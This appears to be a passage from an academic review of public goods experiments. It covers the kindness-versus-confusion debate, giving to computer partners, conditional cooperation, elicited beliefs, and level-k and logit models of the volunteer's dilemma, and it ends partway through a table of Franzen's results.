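Andreoni counted the people who gave anything. He classed those who still gave when paid by rank as confused. He classed as kind the additional people who gave when players saw their rank but earned ordinary payoffs. People who stopped giving merely because they saw their rank could be either. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounted for a third of the giving, kindness for 43% and the unclassified remainder for 23%, which Andreoni summed up as about half kindness and half confusion. Confusion accounted for 81% of giving in round 1 and 14% in round 10.

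If we count tokens instead of people, only 23% of the tokens count as kindness and 28% as confusion. The other 48% disappear when players see their rank, and the design cannot show why players contributed them.

Rank pay also changes how much a mistake costs. In the ordinary game, giving one token costs the giver half a cent. Under rank pay, if the other four give nothing, the same gift drops the giver from a five-way tie worth 80 cents to last place at 65. Selfish logit players with an error parameter of 2.6 cents, the value Anderson and colleagues estimated from late rounds of other experiments, would give exactly zero about 17% of the time in the ordinary game, but 84% of the time under rank pay if the others gave nothing. Their average gift would be just under 5 tokens in both games. An experimenter who compares numbers of free riders, as Andreoni did, could therefore attribute much of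 the giving to kindness even if every player were selfish.

Andreoni also worried about errors in the opposite direction. Rank pay complicates the rules, which may confuse people who would have understood the ordinary game. It also misclassifies as confused anyone who is generous under rank pay, such as the student who gave nothing for five rounds and then gave everything to "give others a chance."

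His best evidence against confusion may be a questionnaire that students answered after the last round. Only two of the 40 in each condition failed to identify the choice that earned the most, yet 22 of the 40 in the ordinary game had given something in the last round.

### Replacing the other players with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban kept the ordinary payoffs but, for some students, replaced the other players with computers. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played in human groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. Everybody had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds and an $m$ of 0.5. The students with computer partners knew that the computers' contributions did not depend on their own, and they saw the computers' total contribution before each decision.

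People gave 52.8% of their tokens in the human groups and 28.6% in the computer groups, or 54% as much. The shares were 62% and 46% in round 1, and 51% and 14% in round 10.

Houser and Kurzban thought their design would understate confusion, because seeing the computers' total in advance makes the incentives clearer. They also said that people who understand the game might still give to a computer to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they don't believe the instructions. A more practical weakness is that the comparison uses only five human groups, which gave unusually large amounts.

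Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, matched the human and computer conditions more closely. Each student with computer partners had a "twin" in a human group, and the computers repeated what the twin's partners had given. A sealed envelope on the desk held the computers' choices, which the student could check at the end. The experiment had 80 students in each condition, groups of four and an $m$ of 0.5. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, report average giving of 32.5% with humans and 16.8% with computers, which is 52% as much. In round 25, people still gave computers 10% of their tokens.

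Cotten and colleagues also describe a one-round game that Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe ran with 85 Cornell students. People gave $2.14 to human groups and $1.16, or 54% as much, to computer groups. Women gave 92 cents more than men when they played with humans and $1.24 more when they played with computers, so the difference with humans may not mean that women were more generous.

The agreement on about half is impressive because the experiments used different students and games. But they all rely on the assumption that nobody who understands the game would give tokens to a computer.

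### Three kinds of mistake

Whether level-k or quantal response models can explain the half of giving that remains depends on what kind of mistake causes it. In a quantal response equilibrium, people err more often when errors lose them less money, so a selfish player should give more to computers when $m$ is higher. What the computers do or receive should not affect how much the player gives. A level-0 player ignores the payoffs, so gifts should be spread evenly over all possible amounts at any $m$. A player might also have misread the game and be choosing sensibly for a different one, such as a game in which giving pays off when others give too. That player's gifts should rise and fall with the partners' gifts.

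Cotten and colleagues can separate some of these possibilities because they repeated the experiment of Goeree, Holt and Laury in which a token pays the giver and the others different amounts. The 23 students with human partners gave 8.8 of their 25 tokens on average, and the 30 with computer partners gave 6.7, about three quarters as much. This is close to the four fifths of giving that is due to noise alone in the logit model fitted to the original data.

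Some of the giving to computers looks like error that increases as the cost of giving falls. In groups of four, raising the return to each member from 2 to 4 cents per token given cut the giver's net cost per token from 3 cents to 1. Gifts rose from 2.7 to 7.7 tokens with computer partners and from 5.2 to 9.9 with human ones. A selfish logit player with an error parameter of 9.5 cents would give 2.7 tokens at the higher cost and 7.2 at the lower one, while a level-0 player would give 12.5 at both.

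But the students also gave more when the computers' supposed return was higher, although the gift cost them the same and no computer received any money. Random errors by selfish players cannot produce this pattern. When Cotten and colleagues fitted the logit model to these gifts, they found statistically significant "altruism" towards the computers, with a dollar of a computer's earnings worth 4 cents to a student and a dollar of a human's worth 5 cents. They think that confused people treat any number that changes between decisions as a hint about what to do.

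The samples are too small to show that the two altruism estimates are equal. But because the estimate is positive even when people play with computers, a positive estimate from play with humans, such as the 0.10 of Goeree and colleagues, does not by itself show that anyone cared about the other players.

### Matching the gifts of a computer

Misreading shows up most clearly in the strategy method, in which each player chooses a gift for every possible average gift by the others. With human partners, about 60% of players are typically conditional cooperators, who choose to give more the more the others give.

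Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people fill in the contribution table for computer partners. The participants divided into the same types as people do with human partners. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half were conditional cooperators, both in this experiment and in a similar test by Ferraro and Vossler. Participants who misunderstood how to maximise their income gave more. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew suggests that many conditional cooperators think generosity will earn them money.

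The 2016 study had to compare its players with people in earlier experiments. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had the same 845 people fill in the table for both human and computer partners. Each player had 20 tokens per game and three partners, with an $m$ of 0.4. The instructions explained that the computers would choose at random and that only the player's own earnings were at stake.

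| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Other patterns | 15% | 15% |
| Average gift (of 20) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 7% of people conditionally cooperated with humans and gave nothing to computers, as someone motivated purely by fairness should. Those who faced computers first gave them 6.0 tokens, not much less than the 7.1 that others gave when they faced humans first, so people do not seem to have treated the two alike just because they filled in two tables. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also gave 64 people a table already filled with zeros, and 70% of them changed it to give something to the computers.

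Neither quantal response nor level 0 predicts that contributions rise across the rows of these tables, because in the linear game a selfish logit player and a random chooser would each give an average amount that stays the same from row to row. Noise could explain why people give something to computers, but not why they give more when the computers give more.

Many participants in Ferraro and Vossler's focus group took the game for an assurance game, in which giving everything pays best if everyone else does the same and giving nothing is the safe choice. They described giving as risky. The instructions may encourage this view, since many experiments call gifts "investments". Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, cite Ferraro and Vossler's finding that people give less to computers when the instructions call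 the gifts donations.

When selfish players misread the game, their beliefs about others affect what they give, but their gifts would not necessarily reveal how deeply they reason. Suppose they wrongly think that matching the average gift earns them the most. A level-1 player expects random partners to give 10 of 20 tokens on average, and so gives 10. A level-2 player expects partners to give 10, and also gives 10. Average giving is then half the endowment at every level, which is about what people give in the first round.

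### Is giving to a computer always a mistake?

People may cooperate with computers out of a habit learned from cooperating with other people. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers, while social preferences drive giving to humans.

Some evidence suggests that people don't treat a computer as a neutral partner. In a prisoner's dilemma in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but they defected 16% more with a roulette wheel. These players knew nothing about how the computer made its choices, however, and may have thought it could learn from theirs. Players in the public goods experiments knew that the computers' gifts were random or fixed in advance, so those computers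 were more like the roulette wheel.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that a habit strong enough to misfire with computers could also misfire with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so gifts to strangers would not reveal a considered preference either. This seems right, but it implies that giving to a computer need not come from misunderstanding the payoffs. A player who gives out of habit is not reasoning a few steps about others, and need not make more errors when errors cost less money. The computer experiments cannot distinguish such a player from a confused one.

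### Asking people whether they understand

To check whether people understood the game, Wang and colleagues repeated the 2016 experiment with modifications, requiring participants to answer a quiz about the payoffs correctly before starting. They then asked participants how much to give to maximise their own earnings if the others gave 30 tokens in total. Only 2.5% misunderstood the game in one study and 4% in the other.

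But in the second study, 74% answered incorrectly when asked whether the gift that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give, a question Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. They suggest that some people wrongly believe their own gift can influence the others' gifts in the same round. Wang's question would miss this error because it fixes the others' total.

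The wording of such questions can push answers either way. Asking whether the best gift depends on others may suggest that it does, especially to someone who has just filled in a table with a row for each thing the others might do. Cotten and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that some people realise zero is best only when the question prompts them, and others answer zero even though they think they are playing an assurance game. In their experiment, 13 of 53 people got the question wrong even though a correct answer earned $1.50.

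Wang and colleagues had 72 people in their second study, too few to show that confusion is unrelated to how people play. Strømland and colleagues point to a larger experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40% of 2,042 people incorrectly answered a question similar to Wang's after passing a quiz.

Fosgaard and Wengström add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter quiz, so their study cannot show that the longer quiz reduced confusion. They also note that Wang's players still gave substantial amounts to computers. If nearly all of these players knew that giving nothing paid best, their giving seems to reflect habit or norms more than miscalculation. In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

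People's accounts of their motives point towards selfishness. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) asked 616 people in Lausanne what had motivated them when they played with humans, and more than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. The participants had no financial reason to answer honestly, but people seldom exaggerate their selfishness.

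### Explaining the game better

If misunderstanding causes much of the giving, explaining the incentives should reduce it. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this on 93 students in Munich, who played in groups of three with 20 tokens each and an $m$ of 0.5. About half of them read an extra passage explaining that giving nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns most when everyone gives everything. These students gave 8.0 tokens on average, while the rest gave 9.2. Of those who read the passage, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

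This is weaker evidence against confusion than it seems. The experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 tokens or more, which is two fifths of the giving. The extra passage also did not significantly change the share of quiz questions people got right (81% with it, 75% without), so it may not have cleared up much confusion.

Cotten and colleagues described a classroom pilot whose instructions explained that the game was about voluntary gifts to a public good and that giving nothing was reasonable. All but 3 of the 25 students identified zero as the choice that paid best, yet giving started at about 50% and fell only to 40% by round 10. Because the pilot had no comparison group, it cannot show whether students stayed generous despite understanding the game better or whether the new wording encouraged them to give.

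Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested understanding through people's choices instead. They used the strategy method with human partners in the linear game and in three games where a selfish player would give some but not all of their tokens. In one of these, a player earns the most by giving 7 of 20 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others give nothing, a player who simply matches them earns £1.47 less than by giving 7, and each of the others earns £2.80 less.

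About a quarter of the people matched their partners' contributions almost exactly in the linear game. Most of them also matched in the other games when doing so raised the group's earnings, but gave the amount that was best for themselves when matching would have left everyone worse off.

A confused person who copies others would not make that distinction, so most of these exact matchers probably understood the payoffs. The result does not extend to everyone whose gifts merely rise with others' gifts. That group is much larger, and made up 69% of the people who played with computers in Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin's experiment.

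## Measured beliefs and conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators have to predict what others will give, so how far they reason can affect how much they contribute, even in the linear game. This holds whether they match others out of fairness or because they wrongly think matching earns them more money.

### How depth changes giving

Suppose level-0 players choose at random, giving 10 of their 20 tokens on average, and every higher-level player gives 60% of what they expect the others to give on average. A level-1 player expects 10 and gives 6. A level-2 player expects 6 and gives 3.6, and a level-3 player expects 3.6 and gives 2.2. In equilibrium everybody gives 0, the only amount that equals 60% of itself. The table also shows the cognitive hierarchy model and players who match the others' average exactly.

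| Level | Gives 60%, level-k | Gives 60%, cognitive hierarchy ($\tau = 1.5$) | Matches exactly, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 | any common amount |

In the cognitive hierarchy column, the population gives 6.1 tokens on average, or 31% of the endowment, compared with 11% when everyone above level 0 is selfish. Exact matchers give half the endowment at every level, so their depth of reasoning cannot be inferred from their gifts.

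Exact matchers give less at higher levels if they know that some people free ride. Suppose 30% of the population always gives nothing and the rest match. A level-1 matcher still expects others to give 10 on average and gives 10. A level-2 matcher expects 30% of the others to give nothing and 70% to give 10, so gives 7. A level-3 matcher gives 4.9. The free riders have the same effect on average contributions as having everyone give 70% of what they expect from others.

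Noisy choice can produce averages similar to those of the level-k model. If a conditional cooperator's utility falls with the square of the distance between their gift and their target, logit choice produces gifts that follow a truncated normal curve centred on the target, as in Keser's game. Exact matchers who expected less than 10 would again have more room to err upwards than downwards, so the only logit equilibrium has an average gift of 10, the same as in the level-k model. For players who aim at 60%, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 tokens gives an equilibrium average of 3.3, which is between the gifts of level-2 and level-3 players in the level-k model.

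The models differ more in what players expect. In the logit equilibrium, everyone expects the true average contribution, while in the level-k model, a player who contributes 3.6 expects others to contribute 6 on average. Testing the models requires measuring both how people want to respond to others' contributions and what they expect those contributions to be.

### Measuring the response to others

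*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) introduced the standard way to measure how people respond to others' gifts. It uses a version of the strategy method with groups of four, 20 tokens each and an $m$ of 0.4. Each person names an ordinary gift, then fills in a schedule with one row for each possible average gift by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenter picks one member of each group at random and uses that person's schedule to set their gift, based on the ordinary gifts of the other three. Any row could count, so people have a reason to fill in each one with the gift they really want to make.

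About a third of the 44 participants gave nothing in every row, and half gave more as the others gave more. Another 14% gave most when the others gave a moderate amount, a pattern researchers call hump-shaped or triangular. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that standard theories of altruism and warm glow predict that people give the same amount in every row. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an online record of attempts to replicate the study, lists an attempt in Russia by Herrmann and Thöni, who found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

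The category of conditional cooperator usually covers anyone whose gifts have a significant rank correlation with the others' average, so it includes both people who match exactly and people who give a token or two more when others give everything. Fallucchi and colleagues report that 551 people in six earlier experiments filled in 397 different schedules, 381 of which only one person chose. They assign each person to the closest of five simple schedules: giving nothing, giving half of what others give, matching exactly, always giving everything, or always giving half the endowment. Of the 2001 participants, 43% are closest to giving nothing, 21% to half-matching and 27% to exact matching. In Fallucchi and colleagues' own sample of 148 people, the shares are 32%, 22% and 27%.

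Depth of reasoning can therefore affect the contributions of about half the population. It matters most for the half-matchers, and it matters for the exact matchers only if they expect some others to contribute less than they do.

Stephen Cheung refined the method by asking participants how much they would contribute for every combination of the others' contributions, instead of only for their average. This matters because people contribute more when the others' contributions are similar than when one person contributes a lot and another contributes little.

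### Working out the game people actually play

If schedules show how people want to respond to others, researchers can use them to work out the equilibria of the game a particular group is playing. Irenaeus Wolff did this at the University of Konstanz in *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*. Wolff put 236 people into groups of three, with 20 euros each and an $m$ of 0.5, and let them give any multiple of 4 euros. Each person first filled in a schedule for all 21 combinations of the other two's gifts, then later joined a new group and played the ordinary game once.

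Wolff treated each schedule as a list of the person's best responses. An equilibrium is a set of three contributions in which each person gives the amount their schedule lists for the other two contributions. Three exact matchers are in equilibrium whenever they all give the same amount, but two exact matchers and a free rider are in equilibrium only when nobody gives.

Wolff classed 60% of participants as conditional cooperators, who on average gave about nine tenths of what the others gave, and 23% as free riders. If everyone except the conditional cooperators gave nothing, the population would on average give 54% of what others gave, close to the 60% in the example above. Wolff then calculated the equilibria for every possible group of three from the 236 people. Giving nothing was the only equilibrium in 60% of groups, while another 38% had more than one equilibrium, often ranging from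 no giving to nearly full giving. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion, which assumes that people dislike earning more or less than others, predicts more than one equilibrium in only 6% of groups.

Participants in one condition saw nothing about their partners before choosing. In a second, they saw both partners' schedules and could use a calculator to look up how each partner would respond to any pair of gifts. In a third, they could also press a button that listed every equilibrium of their group's game, and 90% pressed it. Wolff recruited only people who had already taken part in a public goods experiment and at least four other experiments, so that inexperience would not explain any failures.

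After choosing, each person listed up to four guesses about the pair of contributions their partners had made. A single guess paid 20 euros if it was right. With four guesses, a correct first guess paid 10 euros and a correct last guess paid 3, so people had a reason to keep the list short.

People who expect their schedules to be shown to partners might fill in generous ones so that their partners give more. To limit this, Wolff warned participants only that some of their earlier behaviour might be shown to others, made the game one of six experiments, and paid for only one, chosen at random. He also argues that people who inflated their schedules would have given less than those schedules implied, whereas participants tended to give more.

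### Sensible responses to wrong guesses

The table covers the 188 people who saw their partners' schedules. Ranges give the results with and without the button that listed the equilibria. The chance columns show the results Wolff would expect from matching gifts and guesses to people at random.

| Share of participants who | Only equilibrium is zero | By chance | Several equilibria | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
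| gave a best response to at least one of their guesses | 86–87% | 52% | 70–75% | 36% |
| gave an amount that is part of some equilibrium | 71–72% | 54% | 79–81% | 74% |
| listed a guess that fits an equilibrium | 69–71% | 32% | 61–72% | 36% |
| listed the gifts their partners actually made | 44–48% | 21% | 11–20% | 9% |

Most participants chose a sensible response to an outcome they thought possible, but about two thirds never listed the outcome that occurred. Only 6 of the 60 groups played an equilibrium, and in all six nobody gave anything. Free riders were the easiest partners to predict, since 90% of them gave nothing, as their schedules implied. Even after reading those schedules, a third of participants expected free riders to give something.

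The button did not change how often people chose an equilibrium amount. To check whether three-person games were too complicated, Wolff repeated the experiment with 76 new participants in pairs and an $m$ of 0.75. About 80% gave a best response to one of their guesses, but 40% did not list their partner's gift, even though they could list four of the six possible gifts.

Wolff concludes that theories of social preferences should reconsider their assumption of equilibrium, and suggests level-k as a replacement. Level-k players respond sensibly to wrong beliefs, which is roughly the pattern he found. In groups where zero was the only equilibrium, 62% of conditional cooperators gave zero, but only 48% of the guesses about them were close to zero. People underestimated how strongly others were drawn towards the equilibrium, as players do in the cognitive hierarchy model and in the noisy-choice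 model of Rogers and colleagues, where people think others are less responsive than they are. Guesses about conditional cooperators were too low about as often as they were too high. A mixture of levels can produce both errors. In the 60% example, a level-3 player expects 3.6, which is too low if their partner is a level-1 player who gives 6.

However, Wolff did not fit a level-k model, and his results are stronger evidence against Nash equilibrium than against quantal response equilibrium. Each of two partners could give one of six possible gifts, making 36 possible pairs, and participants listed 2.1 guesses on average. If partners choose noisily, even someone who knows the exact probability of every pair will often miss the one that occurs with so few guesses. The overestimation of free riders is better evidence of wrong beliefs, because free riders' behaviour was hardly noisy.

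The finding that people respond sensibly to their beliefs also depends on counting every guess on the list. In groups where zero was the only equilibrium, people gave a best response to their first guess, supposedly the most likely, 39 to 48% of the time, compared with 46% by chance. In groups with several equilibria, the figures were 48 and 57%, compared with 23% by chance. Hedging is one possible reason people often did not give a best response to their first guess. A person who gives 8 euros does badly if the partners give nothing, so betting on zero as the first guess insures against that outcome. Wolff let people list several guesses partly so that they could state both a true belief and a hedge, but the list does not show which is which.

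### The same equilibria predict other people's gifts

Wolff's *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by 'Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium'* is more favorable to equilibrium. He used the equilibria from the Konstanz schedules to predict giving by different participants in eight sets of one-shot games, six of them from other researchers' experiments. These predictions were more accurate than those of selfish play and of three social-preference models with parameters fixed by earlier work. He did not compare them with level-k or logit models.

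Equilibrium predicted best in the one data set where participants knew their partners' preferences, and it did much better for people who were fairly sure what others would do. Both patterns suggest that its predictions work for the reason the theory gives. But learning others' preferences does not always help much. In an experiment Wolff cites, Brunner and colleagues showed people their opponents' preferences in other two-person games, and equilibrium choices rose from between 42 and 47% to about 51%. Random choice would have produced 50%.

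Wolff now attributes much of the remaining failure to disagreement about which equilibrium to play. When there were several, 36% of participants chose the one best for everybody, and another 36% gave an amount that was not part of any equilibrium. Others chose an equilibrium with middling or very low giving. Two people could reason equally deeply and still misjudge how much the other will give if one aims for the best equilibrium and the other for the most pessimistic one.

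This explanation cannot fully account for the Konstanz results, because more than half of the participants whose groups had only one equilibrium also failed to list their partners' gifts. Wolff's earlier analysis also found that guesses were worse in groups with several equilibria because fewer of their members were free riders, not because of the number of equilibria itself. Level-k is still a reasonable explanation for what people expect, but noise and disagreement over which equilibrium to choose are possible explanations too.

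### Stated beliefs and planned gifts

Conte and Levati (2011), in *Use of data on planned contributions and stated beliefs*, inferred types from what people gave and what they expected, without asking for schedules. Their 480 students in Jena played fifteen one-shot games in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each player had 100 units of money and could give any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, with an $m$ of 0.8. In every round, players divided 100 tokens among the partner's eleven possible gifts to show how likely they thought each one was. In two of the three conditions, they also planned their gift for the next round and stated their beliefs about the next partner. The plan had an even chance of replacing the gift they later chose, so they had a reason to take it seriously.

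Conte and Levati assumed three types of player. Selfish players always give nothing, altruists always give the same positive amount, and conditional cooperators give whatever they think their partner is most likely to give. Everyone also has some probability of choosing at random in any round, which differs between people and can change over time.

Conditional cooperators made up 45 to 53% of the population, depending on the condition and on whether the estimate came from plans or actual gifts. Selfish players made up 16 to 32% and altruists 16 to 38%. Among the people whom Conte and Levati could classify confidently from both plans and actual gifts, about four in five were the same type in both. Planned gifts were slightly higher than actual ones, and Conte and Levati attribute the difference to people revising their beliefs between the plan and the choice.

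On average, people were estimated to choose at random about half the time in the first round (55% in one condition, 47% in the other) and 20 to 24% of the time by the last round. All of them had answered every question in a comprehension test correctly before starting. These errors are like those of a level-0 player and do not depend on how much they cost. Some of the measured noise may come from people responding to a belief that the model does not capture. For example, a conditional cooperator might aim at the average expected gift instead of the most likely one.

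This model explains how much people contribute, given their beliefs, but it doesn't explain the beliefs themselves. Level-k could explain those beliefs in the first round, before anyone has seen what others do. In later rounds people also learn from what past partners contributed. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in contributions to people who want to contribute somewhat less than others.

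### Do beliefs cause gifts?

All this evidence has been interpreted as beliefs influencing contributions, but contributions could also influence beliefs. Someone who has decided to give 10 tokens may assume that others are like them and report expecting 10. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. It would make people look like conditional cooperators even if they never considered what others would do when deciding how much to give. A person with no other information about strangers has some reason to treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do.

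The Jena estimates are especially exposed to this objection because they define a conditional cooperator as someone whose gift equals the gift they think most likely. People who project their own choices onto others would also fit that definition. Wolff asked for guesses after people had chosen, when they might also have wanted to justify their choices. He cites work by Breuer and Hüwe, who identify false consensus as a main reason people are too optimistic about others, but argues that it should have no effect when people can see their partners' schedules.

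The strategy method avoids the problem because the experimenter specifies what the others give, so participants cannot project their own choice onto them. Half the participants respond to that information. This shows that many people would respond to beliefs about others' gifts if they had them, but not that the beliefs they state in an ordinary game drive their gifts.

Wolff's comparison between conditions gives more direct evidence. In groups where zero was the only equilibrium, 56% of people chose it without seeing their partners' schedules, and 71 to 72% chose it after seeing them. If information about others changes what people give, their expectations must have some effect. The comparison group contained only 36 people, and the difference was marginally significant.

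Half-matchers offer a sharper test, which these studies do not report. A half-matcher who gives 4 tokens because of their beliefs should expect the others to give 8, while one who projects their own choice onto others should expect 4. The distinction also matters for measuring depth of reasoning. In the level-k example, a player always gives 40% less than they expect from others, so a researcher can identify the player's level from that expectation. A player who gives 6 and projects that choice onto others reports a belief of 6, and so looks like a level-2 player who failed to respond correctly instead of a level-1 player.

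Measuring beliefs also has more mundane problems. Conte and Levati used a quadratic scoring rule, which pays 100 to someone who puts all their tokens on the right gift and nothing to someone who puts them all on a wrong one. People maximise their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs, but the incentive to be precise is weak. Someone who thinks two gifts equally likely expects 75 from reporting 50 tokens on each and 74 from reporting 60 and 40. Conte and Levati also note that the rule is hard to understand, and that some experiments, but not all, have found that asking for beliefs changes what people give.

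### When reasoning further means giving more

In the examples so far, players who reason further give less or the same, but repetition can reverse this. Grandjean, Lefebvre and Mantovani (2022), in *Preferences and strategic behavior in public goods games*, sorted people by their inclination to cooperate and their strategic ability, then grouped similar people for a repeated game with a known end. The groups that sustained high giving were those whose members both leaned towards cooperation and had the strategic ability to see that continuing to cooperate would pay. This is consistent with the level-k example, where people play only once and so cannot influence what others do later. Researchers therefore cannot take high giving in a repeated game as a sign of shallow reasoning.

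Payoffs can have the same effect in a one-shot game. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* studies two-person prisoner's dilemmas in which each player is altruistic to some degree and does not know how altruistic the other is. Each player compares the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which the paper calls greed, with the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, which it calls fear. When fear is greater than greed, cooperation becomes more attractive as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate.

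Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone cooperator loses 2 while the defector gains 2. Fear is then 2 and greed is 1. If altruism weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everybody cooperates and another in which nobody does. Level-k reasoning leads towards the cooperative one. A level-1 player expects the other player to cooperate half the time, and cooperates if their own altruism weight is at least 0.6, which is true of 60% of players. The share who cooperate rises to 69% at level 2 and 77% at level 3.

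In the two-person linear public goods game, however, fear and greed are equal, because keeping a token gains the player $1-m$ whatever the other does. A player gives if their altruism exceeds $(1-m)/m$, which is one third when $m$ is 0.75. As with selfish players, this choice does not depend on what they expect the other to do or how many steps they reason.

Players in the paper's model who guard against wrong beliefs act on more pessimistic ones. In one example, a player's best guess is that 64% of potential partners are altruistic enough to support cooperation. Slight doubt lowers the share the player acts on to 57%, and stronger doubt lowers it to 36%, which is too low for cooperation under the paper's rule. When this caution is combined with logit choice, ordinary quantal response equilibrium is the special case where players trust their beliefs completely.

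The paper proposes a test but reports no experiment. Among people who are equally altruistic and expect the same from their partner, those who are more confident in that expectation should cooperate more often. Spreading tokens over possible gifts, as the students in Jena did, would not measure this confidence, because a person can be quite sure that a partner's gift is unpredictable. Researchers would have to ask separately how much people trust their own estimates, or measure how much they dislike bets with unknown odds.

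## Threshold games and the volunteer's dilemma

In a threshold game, the group gets the public good only if enough people give. A selfish player gains from giving only if the gift brings the group exactly to the threshold, so, unlike in the linear game, even a selfish player has to predict what others will do. Depth of reasoning should therefore show in people's choices.

### When one more giver matters

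In a threshold game, each of $n$ players either contributes $K$ or keeps it. If at least $t$ players contribute, everyone receives $V$. Otherwise everyone receives $L$, and the contributors get no refund. $V-K$ is larger than $L$, so a player would rather pay than go without the good. When $t$ is 1, the game is called the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. A standard example is a group of bystanders at an accident, where one phone call is enough and each person would prefer someone else to make it.

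Suppose each of the others gives with probability $p$. One more gift matters only if exactly $t-1$ of the others give, which happens with probability

$$q(p) = \binom{n-1}{t-1}\,p^{\,t-1}(1-p)^{\,n-t}.$$

In that event the gift is worth $V-L$ to the giver. It costs $K$ in any event, so a selfish player gives if $(V-L)\,q(p)$ exceeds $K$. In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone gives with the same probability, and that probability leaves everyone indifferent between giving and keeping:

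$$q(p) = \frac{K}{V-L}.$$

There are also equilibria in which exactly $t$ people give, but strangers who cannot talk cannot agree on who those people will be. If $t$ is above 1, nobody giving is also an equilibrium.

In the volunteer's dilemma, $q(p)$ is simply the chance that none of the others volunteers, $(1-p)^{n-1}$, and the mixed equilibrium is

$$p = 1-\left(\frac{K}{V-L}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

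If $V$ is 1 and $L$ and $K$ are both 0.2, then $K/(V-L)$ is 0.25, and each person volunteers 75% of the time in a pair and 24% of the time in a group of six. The chance that nobody volunteers also rises with group size, from 6% in a pair to 19% in a group of six and towards 25% in very large groups. To keep each player indifferent, the chance that none of the others volunteers has to stay at 25% whatever the group size.

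### Predictions that alternate

A level-1 player thinks that each of the others volunteers half the time. In a pair, volunteering therefore gains 0.4 on average and costs 0.2, so the level-1 player volunteers. A level-2 player expects this and keeps the money. In a group of six, a level-1 player sees only a 1 in 32 chance that none of the other five volunteers, and keeps the money. A level-2 player therefore expects no one else to volunteer, and volunteers.

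| Player | Group of 2 | Group of 3 | Group of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| Level 1 | volunteers | indifferent | keeps |
| Level 2 | keeps | indifferent | volunteers |
| Level 3 | volunteers | indifferent | keeps |

The plain level-k model predicts the same volunteering rate in groups of six, nine and twelve, because the pattern for six also holds for the larger groups. In the cognitive hierarchy model the rate falls with group size, because players above level 1 still expect some of the others to choose at random. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player expects 20% of the others to volunteer. In a group of six, this leaves a 33% chance that nobody else will, so volunteering has the higher expected payoff. In a group of nine the chance is 17%, and the level-2 player keeps the money.

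The logit equilibrium has to satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{(V-L)\,q(p)-K}{\mu}.$$

At the mixed Nash equilibrium, volunteering and not volunteering have the same expected payoff, so a logit player would choose each half the time. If the Nash rate of volunteering is below half, noise therefore raises it. More volunteering makes it less worthwhile to volunteer, so the equilibrium rate with noise lies between the Nash rate and one half. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, show that the rate lies in this range for any amount of noise and any distribution of errors. The prediction is unusually easy to refute, because a rate outside the range contradicts every version of the model with selfish players.

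Noise also reverses the Nash prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. When a group is very large, one more volunteer almost never matters, so volunteering loses about $K$. A logit player still volunteers with probability at least $1/(1+e^{K/\mu})$. This minimum does not shrink as the group grows, so the chance that nobody volunteers falls to zero. In the cognitive hierarchy model, level-0 players similarly keep the volunteering rate at or above half their share of the population.

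### Groups of 2 to 101

Axel Franzen (1995) had people play the volunteer's dilemma once, with a benefit of 100, a cost of 50 and nothing for anyone if nobody volunteered. The table compares the volunteering rates he observed with the predictions of four models that assume selfish players. The logit column uses an error parameter of 50 for every group size.

| Group size | Volunteered | Nash | Logit, $\mu = 50$ | Cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 1.5$ | Cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 0.55$ |
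|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 42% | 36% | 29% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
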